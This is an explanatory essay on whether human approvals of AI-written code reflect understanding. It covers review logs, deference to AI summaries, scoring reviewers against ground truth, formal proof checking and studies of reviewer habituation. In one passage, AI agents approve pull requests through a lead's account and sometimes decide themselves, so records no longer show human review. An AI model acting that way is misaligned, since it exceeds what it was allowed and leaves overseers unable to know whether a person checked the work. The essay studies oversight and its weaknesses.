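# Telling understanding from approval in AI-assisted review

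## What an approval records and what it leaves out

In assisted review, a person decides whether to accept an AI system's output, with help from an AI's summary, explanation or critique of it. This is now common in software development, where AI systems write much of the new code and a person often has to approve a change before it goes live. The approval goes into a log, which managers and auditors read as evidence that someone examined the work. But the log contains very little about whether that person understood the work.

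Suppose an online shop loses some orders because its payment provider is slow to answer. A member of the team hands the problem to an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself. The agent's fix is to resend the payment request, up to three times, whenever ten seconds pass without an answer. But the first request may have gone through with only the answer lost, and a second request would then charge the customer twice. To prevent this, the agent's code creates a reference number before the first attempt and attaches it to every request, and the provider ignores any request whose number it has already processed. The change is sound. A second AI system reads it and posts a summary: the change adds repeat attempts for slow payments, guards against double charging, and looks ready to approve. A developer on the team approves it.

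### What the platform stores at each step

Many teams do this work on GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code. A proposed change is called a pull request, each saved version of it is a commit, and accepting it into the shared code is a merge. The payment change goes through the following steps.

| Step | What the platform stores | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the change | The commits, sometimes with a marker naming the agent | How much of it a person directed or read |
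| A pull request opens | The account, the time, the description | Whether a person or an agent prepared it |
| Automated tests run | The test's name, the commit, start and finish times, the result | Whether any test covers a lost answer |
| The second AI posts its summary | The text and the time | Whether the developer read it, and whether before or after the code |
| The developer reads | Nothing | Which lines she looked at and what she made of them |
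| The developer decides | Nothing | Her reasons |
| She submits the approval | Her account, the verdict, the time, the commit | Whether she, or an agent using her account, made the decision |
| The change merges | The account and the time | Whether a person or a script did it, and on whose instruction |

Any understanding happens in the two rows where the platform stores nothing. A reviewer can approve without writing anything but must supply some text to request changes, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the documentation for software that reads and writes these records.

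An approval does not even establish that a person was involved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of pull requests at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where Manji is technical lead. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent working through Manji's account. Some of the approvals that agents submitted this way relayed Manji's decision, while in others the agent decided. Manji did not record which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart.

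Even when a person made the decision, the approval record can omit how they reached it and what conditions they set. One engineer at the company told Manji that agents read the changes and draft the reviews, and that the engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides. GitHub records this process as a single approval. The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", a further fix to a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

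Approvals are weak evidence of understanding, and a missing log entry is also weak evidence that nobody looked at a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular code repositories, found no recorded human participation in 84% of them, but maintainers may well inspect a change without leaving a comment.

### Four ways to reach the same correct approval

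The developer was right to approve the payment change. She could have got there in at least four ways.

The reviewer may have understood the code. In that case, she found the line that creates the reference number, saw that it sits above the retry loop, and concluded that every retry carries the same number. She could tell a colleague that moving the line inside the loop would make each attempt look like a new payment to the provider.

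Or she may have read "guards against double charging" in the AI's summary and approved the change on the strength of it. This is deference, which means accepting the AI's verdict only because the AI gave it. She could have read the summary and still had a reason of her own, if it had led her to the right line and she had checked that line. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an essay on how people delegate work to AI agents, Lumbroso points out that the same sentence in a summary can inform a supervisor or merely secure approval, and that the wording alone doesn't show which. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Review tools now put the verdict up front. Since September 2026, the overview comment in every GitHub Copilot review has included a judgment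 on whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

A third possibility is that she approved the change out of habit. It was short, the tests had passed, and she approves changes like that several times a day. In that case, she neither formed her own view about double charging nor adopted the AI's.

Finally, she may have reached the correct verdict by luck. Suppose she read the code carefully but wrongly concluded that the program repeats a request only after the provider has refused the payment. A refused payment moves no money, so she would have ruled out a double charge for the wrong reason.

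The stored review is the same in all four cases: her account, the word "approved", a time, a commit and an empty text field. Real approvals also mix these sources. A developer can understand the loop but take the AI's word for how the provider treats reference numbers.

These cases lead to different decisions only when the work is wrong. If the line that creates the reference number is moved inside the loop, customers with slow connections start paying twice. The tests may still pass, because the loop never repeats in a test where the provider answers promptly. If the developer understands the code, she rejects this version. If she defers to the AI, she rejects it only if the AI noticed the mistake. If she is acting out of habit or on her lucky misreading, she approves it.

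It is hard to tell how common the other three are, but approving without understanding is not rare. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The true share who approve code they do not fully understand may be higher, since it is unflattering to admit.

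### Scoring verdicts against the truth

If someone knows which items are flawed, a reviewer's verdicts become much more informative than a count of approvals. The two most useful measures are the catch rate, which is the share of flawed items the reviewer rejects or flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects or flags. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

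A reviewer's scores should be compared with the always-accept baseline, which is the score a reviewer would get by agreeing with the AI every time. In an invented example, an AI assistant recommends approving 100 changes, ten of which are flawed. A reviewer who always agrees is right 90 times without opening a file, but has a catch rate of zero. A more careful reviewer rejects six of the flawed changes and, by mistake, nine of the sound ones. This gives a catch rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 87 correct verdicts, three fewer than the reviewer who always agrees. Whether catching six flaws is worth nine needless rejections depends on how much harm the flaws would do and how much extra work the rejections cause. If the flaws would cause double charges in a payment system, it probably is.

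The baseline rises as the assistant improves. If the assistant flags four of the ten flawed changes and none of the sound ones, a reviewer who always agrees with it is right on 94 of the 100 changes and has a catch rate of 40%. A 40% catch rate therefore doesn't show that the reviewer contributed anything. To show a contribution, the reviewer has to catch some of the six flaws that the assistant missed.

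An ordinary review log isn't enough for any of these calculations, because it doesn't record which approved changes were flawed. Some flaws surface months later or never.

### Why approval used to say more

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that programming without AI also tested whether the programmer understood the code. A programmer with a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code had to understand that code first, because otherwise the change would most likely fail and everyone would see the failure. Spinellis calls this a "built-in control gate". When an AI has written the change and it has already passed the automated tests, no objective mechanism remains to determine whether the person accepting the change understands it. Reviewers have to judge their own understanding instead, which people do badly.

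The argument is right that the old gate has gone, but that gate was weaker than it sounds. It tested only the author's understanding. Reviewers of human-written code could always approve a change without understanding it, and Wu and colleagues cite research from 2013, before coding agents, which found that understanding the change was what reviewers struggled with most. Even the author needed only enough understanding to make the change work in the cases they tried, and could easily have written the repeat attempts without thinking about a lost answer.

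A reviewer did have some assurance that one person, the author, had worked through the code. In the payment example, nobody may have done so. The team member typed a request, the agent wrote the code, another AI described it, and the developer approved it.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. The share who would block approval while doubts remained was 43.9% for AI-written changes and 19.4% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review of AI-written changes for 29.3%, about twice the share for human-written changes. These answers suggest that reviewers are trying to restore the missing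 test by doing the reasoning themselves. But the answers are self-reported, and they are hard to reconcile with the other survey, in which half of developers said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand.

### When approvals grow and understanding does not

The volume of work makes this pressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Human review becomes the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that this had already happened, and the team could move only as fast as humans could review. Anthropic responded by adding automated reviewers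 and reserving human review for regulated or critical code, with people checking a sample of the automated approvals.

Suppose the developer at the shop used to review ten changes a day and understood all ten. With AI summaries she approves forty, and the log records forty approvals no matter how many she understands. If she now understands twenty, the assistance has doubled the amount of work that a person understands, even though she doesn't understand the other twenty changes she approves. If she still understands only ten, she approves four times as many changes with no more human oversight than before, and thirty of her approvals each day are for changes she couldn't explain the safety of.

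Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) call approval without comprehension "meaningless" in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They also note that the figures AI companies publish about their automated research, such as productivity and how often staff have to intervene, don't measure what staff understand.

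An approval establishes who is responsible for a change, even when the reviewer only deferred to an AI. Deferring to a good AI reviewer may also produce better code than relying on a tired human one. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. But a reviewer who only defers lets through every flaw the AI misses, so the organisation has one check where its records show two. That may be acceptable for a change to a button's colour, but for payments, or for the code that trains the next AI system, somebody should know whether a change had one check or two.

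The first step in finding out whether reviewers understand what they approve is to decide what they need to understand about a given item, since judging the payment change doesn't require knowing the whole payment system. Activity records come next because they already exist, followed by reviewers' ratings of their own understanding, which are nearly as easy to collect. Reviewers are then tested on tasks they can fail: catching planted errors (flaws added to the queue on purpose), predicting what a system will do, explaining the work and changing it, and stating how confident they are. Deference needs a separate check, because a reviewer with a good assistant can do well on several of these tasks by copying it. It makes sense to combine the measures in an audit only after these steps.

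## Deciding what the reviewer has to understand

Whether a reviewer understood a change is too vague to test until whoever runs the review decides what the reviewer has to understand. The developer who approved the payment fix might know exactly what the code does but have no idea how it would behave during an outage.

### Four objects of understanding

A reviewer can understand what an output says or does, why it is right, what will happen if it is accepted, or how the system that made it tends to behave. Each kind of understanding needs its own question to check it.

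| What to understand | Question about the payment change | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the output says or does | If the provider never answers, how many requests does the program send? | Four: the original and three repeats |
| Why it is right | The first request went through but its answer was lost. Why doesn't the second one charge the customer again? | Both carry the same reference number, and the provider ignores numbers it has already processed |
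| What will follow from accepting it | What happens at the checkout if the provider stops answering for an hour? | Customers wait up to 40 seconds, and the provider receives up to four requests per order while it is trying to recover |
| How the system that made it tends to behave | Asked to automate refunds, would this agent guard against paying one twice without being told to? | A prediction based on the agent's earlier work, since nothing in this change settles it |

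People easily mistake understanding an agent's plan for understanding its code. Experienced developers often treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They may understand the plan and still not know what the code does. What the reviewer sees also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. It would be unfair to test that person on the commands, and a mistake to assume they had checked them.

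Regulation doesn't settle the choice either. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and to interpret its outputs, but a reviewer could do both in general and still be unable to explain why a particular output is right.

### Knowing that something is true and understanding it

Understanding something takes more than knowing that it is true. A person can see that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Many of the philosophers covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) hold that understanding means grasping how things depend on each other, so that a person can tell which changes in one part will change another. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict what will happen if a part is altered.

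A reviewer can know the correct reason for a conclusion without understanding how the reason supports it. The philosopher Alison Hills describes someone who accepts, on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. This person can repeat the reason but may have only a dim sense of how it supports the conclusion. Hills thinks they lack "cognitive control", the ability to work with the connection and draw further inferences from it. A developer who has read that customers are safe "because every retry carries the same number" is in the same position if she can't say what would happen if the retries carried different numbers.

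Some philosophers deny that this ability sets understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing a traffic light is red takes an ability, since the person must be able to get the colour right when the light changes. This dispute matters little for designing a test, because both sides accept that a person who understands something can do things with it.

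AI summaries are supposed to give people understanding just by telling them something, so it matters whether that is possible. Hills doubts it, arguing that understanding is a skill and skills are hard to pass on in words. Stephen Grimm offers the counterexample that if you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once. But you already know how traffic delays people. Similarly, a summary that mentions reference numbers could give understanding to a developer who knows how payment providers use them, but a developer who doesn't could only repeat what it says.

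Even when a reviewer gains understanding from a summary, she may not be able to tell whether the summary is accurate. Suppose a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and only one of many sources gives the right cause. Hills and Duncan Pritchard hold that someone who happens to consult that source can come to understand why the house burned down. By the same reasoning, a developer can learn from an accurate summary why a change is safe, even if the assistant that wrote it is unreliable. She would then pass a test on that change, but passing wouldn't show that she would have noticed a false summary.

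### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) makes the idea of dependence more exact. He argues that a good explanation shows both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions, so people can use it to answer "what if things had been different" questions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a long straight wire that carries an evenly spread electric charge. The strength of the electric field around it is

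E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists can derive the formula from Coulomb's law, which describes how charges act on each other, together with the shape of the wire and the spread of the charge. The same method gives the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a plane. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because repainting it would leave the field unchanged.

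Suppose two developers explain why the payment change won't charge anyone twice. One says that the code creates the reference number before the retry loop, and the other says that the tests passed. Both statements are true, but only the first explains why the change is safe. None of the tests simulates a lost answer, so the faulty version, which creates the number inside the loop, would pass them too.

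Most explanations also hold only within limits. A spring's pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched so far that it breaks. A shared reference number prevents a second charge only while the provider keeps the number. If the provider deletes its records after a day, a retry two days later could charge the customer again. A developer who understands the fix should know to ask how long the provider keeps them.

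Two natural tests for this kind of understanding are prediction and alteration. In a prediction test, the examiner changes a condition and asks for the result, such as what a customer might pay if the line moved inside the loop. In an alteration test, the examiner names a result and asks how to get it. For example, the examiner might ask the developer to make the program safe to restart after a crash between the first and second attempts. She would need to save the reference number before sending the first request, because otherwise the restarted program would create a new one. The summary's phrase "guards against double charging" would not help her with either task.

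A reviewer only needs to ask questions whose answers could change the verdict. Critics argue that on Woodward's account, a more detailed explanation is always better because it answers more questions. Taken literally, that standard would require the developer to understand even the processor her code runs on.

### Proofs that nobody needs to understand

If a machine can establish that work is correct, requiring a person to understand it too may seem wasteful. The best case for this view comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its reliability, which this kind of checking directly supports. No researcher can personally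 verify every result, a limit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

Machine checking has also become much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) roughly estimates that translating the 166-page paper into Lean by hand would have taken 132,800 hours of work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there is now little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof "mostly incomprehensible".

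A smaller example makes it easier to see what is missing. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, such a map can be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This condition does guarantee that the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. It consists of three short formulas. Their Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed.

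Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm this. Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified the example in another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. But the calculation doesn't show why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looks like a "massive miracle". A determinant of this kind could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel.

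Tao then gives an explanation that removes most of the mystery. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial. This means three different pairs give the same product, so the map as a whole can't be reversed. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly. It remains clear which root belongs to which polynomial, so the map can be reversed locally. The last step is to choose a slice of these pairs that three ordinary coordinates can describe. That works for only one of three types of slice, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why.

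Someone who had only checked the calculation could be certain that the conjecture was false without being able to say why three points share an output. After reading Tao's explanation, they can explain this and work out that there are usually four ways to split the product of a linear and a cubic polynomial. Checking the calculation is enough if the reviewer only has to decide whether to believe the result, because the remaining gap in Tao's explanation doesn't make the counterexample less certain.

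### What the check leaves to people

A successful Lean check confirms that the formal proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure the statement is the intended one. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the two-line version is false.

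That mistake would show up when nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse, because its proof passes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. Xena reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code alongside a paper could easily assume so. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

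Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised mathematics, comes with a warning that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

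The same problem arises in software. AI agents built a file-compression program in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also be true of a program that did nothing to the data. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes setting another AI agent to attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found that a malformed file could crash the part that reads archives, which the proofs didn't cover. It also found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

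The checker can be wrong too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsense proof by exploiting a bug in how it handled text. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and a list of the proof's assumptions would have alerted a careful reader. Such bugs are a smaller worry than a wrong theorem statement, because a second, independent checker will often catch them, but it would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

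So with a check of this kind, the reviewer can accept the output without understanding why it is right. She still has to understand what it says, including what the check covered, and what will follow from accepting it. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The compression program is a small example, since the crash was in a part that nobody had thought to ask for a proof of.

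Checkers also make alteration tests harder to interpret. A team led by the mathematician Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze. According to slides from the developers of Lean (2026), the team also used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof "without fully understanding" it. A developer can likewise keep editing code she doesn't understand until the tests pass. Her alteration is better evidence of understanding if she has to say what it will do before she runs anything.

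### What happens to reviewers who rarely need to understand

If checks take over more of the work, reviewers will get less practice at understanding it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need to know what the system is doing and in what circumstances, judge its output critically, and be skilled in the task itself. People keep these abilities by using them, and approving an agent's work gives them few occasions to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983, where operators lose practice on routine work and then have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

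One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast reviewers lose their skills or how many more errors they miss as a result. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older forms of automation, self-reports or tasks such as essay writing. A harmful effect is plausible, but its size among people who review agents' work is uncertain.

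They recommend automated checks for any property that requires no judgement, because people have limited attention and stop reading what they approve when there is too much of it. Requiring a reviewer to understand everything would cause the same fatigue. They also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep their skills.

### When to require understanding

A reasonable rule is to require understanding when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and no trusted check would catch it. If such a check exists, the reviewer has to understand what it covers.

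Under this rule, nobody needs to check that a developer understands a change to a button's colour. For the payment change, she has to be able to explain why a second request is harmless, because no existing test covers a lost response from the provider. A colleague could add a test that discards the response and counts the charges. Once the developer had confirmed that the test does this, she could rely on it and spend her time on what would happen in an outage. She should still work through some well-tested changes without the assistant, or she may lose the ability to notice missing tests.

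## Reading approval rates, speed and other activity records

Even if nobody tests the developer at the online shop, the review log records how many changes she approved, how long each waited, what she wrote about it, how often she went against the AI's recommendation and sometimes what she edited. People who run a review process usually look at these records first because they already exist. The records can help identify reviews that deserve a closer look, but almost any pattern in them has several possible causes.

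### What an approval rate depends on

An approval rate mixes three quantities. Let p be the share of items that are flawed, f the false-alarm rate and h the catch rate. The items a reviewer approves are the sound ones she doesn't wrongly reject, which make up (1 − p)(1 − f) of the total, and the flawed ones she misses, which make up p(1 − h). So her approval rate A is

A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

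The log contains A but not p, f or h, and one equation can't fix three unknowns.

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 items, of which 20 are flawed. A reviewer with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate approves 882 of the 980 sound items and about 11 of the flawed ones. Her approval rate is about 89%, and she catches about 9 flaws. A colleague who rejects the same number of items (about 107) at random has the same approval rate but catches only about 2 flaws.

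When flaws are this rare, the catch rate hardly affects the approval rate. If the first reviewer caught all 20 flaws and raised the same number of false alarms, her approval rate would fall only from 89.3% to 88.2%. Becoming slightly fussier about code layout could easily lower it more.

The approval rate does limit how high the catch rate can be. Someone who approved 995 of the 1,000 items rejected five, so she caught at most five of the 20 flaws. But this calculation needs an estimate of the number of flaws. Without one, we can't rule out that even a reviewer who approved everything was right every time.

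An expert has to re-check some of the items to find the missing numbers. Going through the 107 rejections would show that about 9 were justified. The missed flaws are harder to find because only 11 of the 893 approvals contain one. A random sample of 200 approvals would include two or three of these on average, and about 6% of such samples would include none.

### Permission prompts and plans

Approval rates also vary widely with what people are approving. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before running a command and can present a plan for approval before starting work. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

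The contrast suggests that people who use the tool are quite willing to say no, but that something about the prompts makes them say it less often. Anthropic's explanation is that many users click through the prompts reflexively. Users can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

That is plausible, but the same figures could arise if every user read every prompt. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of them ask for something the user doesn't want, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Plans also leave more room for disagreement, since a user may reject a harmless plan in favor of another approach. A difference in p could therefore produce much of the gap without any difference in attention.

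Users also change which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The 97% figure covers only the remaining prompts. Anthropic published the figure while announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so the company had a reason to stress how badly people review them. Its controlled study with paid testers is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

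Some supervision never appears in an approval log. Someone who stops a coding agent twice in an hour may be watching it more closely than someone who clicks "approve" sixty times. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

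### Approval rates that rise with experience

Following the same reviewers over time compares each person with her own earlier behaviour, which avoids one problem with a single rate. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub repositories. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

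The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten stages. The approval rate rose unevenly from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

These approval rates look low because a GitHub review can also consist of comments without a verdict. Such reviews made up about 61% of reviews in the earliest stage and 52% in the latest, so their decline accounts for about nine of the 14.5 points by which approval rose. One pull request can receive several reviews, so a reviewer who comments on a change and later approves it has a 50% approval rate for that change. If she approves the next one straight away, her rate goes up even though she has accepted both.

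Reviewers also left 22% fewer inline comments per review, down from 1.01 in the earlier half to 0.79 in the later half. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose about 3.5-fold, from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories to check whether reviewers had simply become more lenient. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, they approved agent-written changes about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones, partly because the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%. That rate was even lower in July, but the July figure is based on only 207 reviews. The study also compares groups rather than individuals, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written changes in both periods to measure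 how their own approval rates changed.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) confirmed the rise for agent-written changes but found no clear trend for human-written ones. They describe the rise as small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Trust, workload or habit

*Habituation at the Gate* offers three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned from experience to trust the agents' code more, they may have approved more because their workload grew, or they may have fallen into a habit of approving with less inspection. The paper favours habit, made worse by workload. That is reasonable, but the data also fit the other explanations.

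The argument that reviewers approved more out of habit rests mainly on their comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (rank correlation −0.556). The paper's argument is that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. But a comment usually records a problem or a question, and a reviewer who inspects good code closely may find no problems and have no questions. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. A shift from comment-only reviews to approvals would also lower the comment count almost automatically.

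The delay is counted from when the pull request opens, so it includes nights, weekends and time spent on other work. It may have grown because reviewers had a backlog or because agents submitted changes at different hours. The correlation between delay and approval was only 0.08, which gives little support to the idea that overloaded reviewers give in and approve.

Several of the researchers' checks bear on whether the extra trust was justified. The median size of the pull requests didn't fall, so reviewers weren't simply getting smaller changes, though changes of the same size can still be better written. Approval rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one person. The human-written changes show that reviewers didn't become lenient about everything, but the same pattern would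 appear if the agents had improved, and all four agents in the main analysis received updates during 2025.

The best evidence that reviewers changed comes from people who reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts for GitHub Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7), so an improvement in only one agent is unlikely to explain the rise. But all three agents may have improved together, and these averages come from few reviewers.

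Neither paper measured code quality, which is needed to choose between the explanations. A could rise because p, f or h fell. If p fell, the agents were making fewer mistakes. If f fell, reviewers were rejecting a smaller share of sound changes, which is an improvement. Only a fall in h means that reviewers were missing a larger share of the flaws. The follow-up suggests comparing defect rates after the changes were merged, which would at least show whether more flaws were getting through.

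Other records point in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. This fall and the rise in approvals could both be real, since more changes can get a review while each review gets less attention. The periods studied also barely overlap.

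Some trends in these records reverse when the counting method changes. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reviews it might count as an independent reviewer, or as an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. The rate of independent review for agent-written changes is higher than the rate for human-written changes if she counts as an independent reviewer, and lower if she counts as an author.

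### What reviewers say they look at

Surveys and interviews can provide some of the information missing from the logs. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review agent-written code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach. Only 38% relied on automated tests. People who write code for scientific research seem to check differently. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, a 2026 study, 52.8% of the responses mentioned running the code and 19.4% mentioned reading it.

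Review platforms don't record most of this work, even if a developer spends an hour running the payment change on her own computer and cutting the connection to see what happens.

Reviewers may comment less on AI-written work because they are checking it in other ways. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners to rank eight review activities by the time they take, with 1 for the most time. Running the code locally had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes, at 6.06 compared with 5.25 for human-written ones. The ranks show only relative time, but a reviewer who works like this could leave fewer comments on an AI-written change and still test it more thoroughly.

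The same survey makes the rising approval rates harder to interpret. In it, 64.9% of respondents said they start with less trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, yet reviewers in the GitHub data were approving agent-written changes more readily by June 2025. Some of the survey's respondents came from the dataset behind those figures. Perhaps reviewers start out suspicious but find the code convincing, or perhaps they are less suspicious in practice than they say.

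The largest of these studies gives some support to both the hopeful and the worrying explanations. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Reviewers who have made that shift would write fewer comments about individual lines.

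But 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. And 47% said this had become more common since the arrival of AI-written code, while 19% said it had become less common. One interviewee said that people submitting changes "want an approval, they don't want a review". So workload does seem to affect how carefully people review, even though the delays on GitHub are poor evidence of it.

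Careful review of one kind of item is also a poor predictor of careful review of another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of these quick approvals will have been sensible, because the action was familiar or could do little harm. Developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) likewise described reviewing production code more strictly than internal or experimental work.

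A single approval rate for each reviewer averages over items of different types and risk levels. If the developer mostly reviews payment code and her colleague mostly reviews changes to button colours, he will probably have the higher approval rate even if he is the more careful of the two. It makes more sense to compare reviewers on items of similar type and risk.

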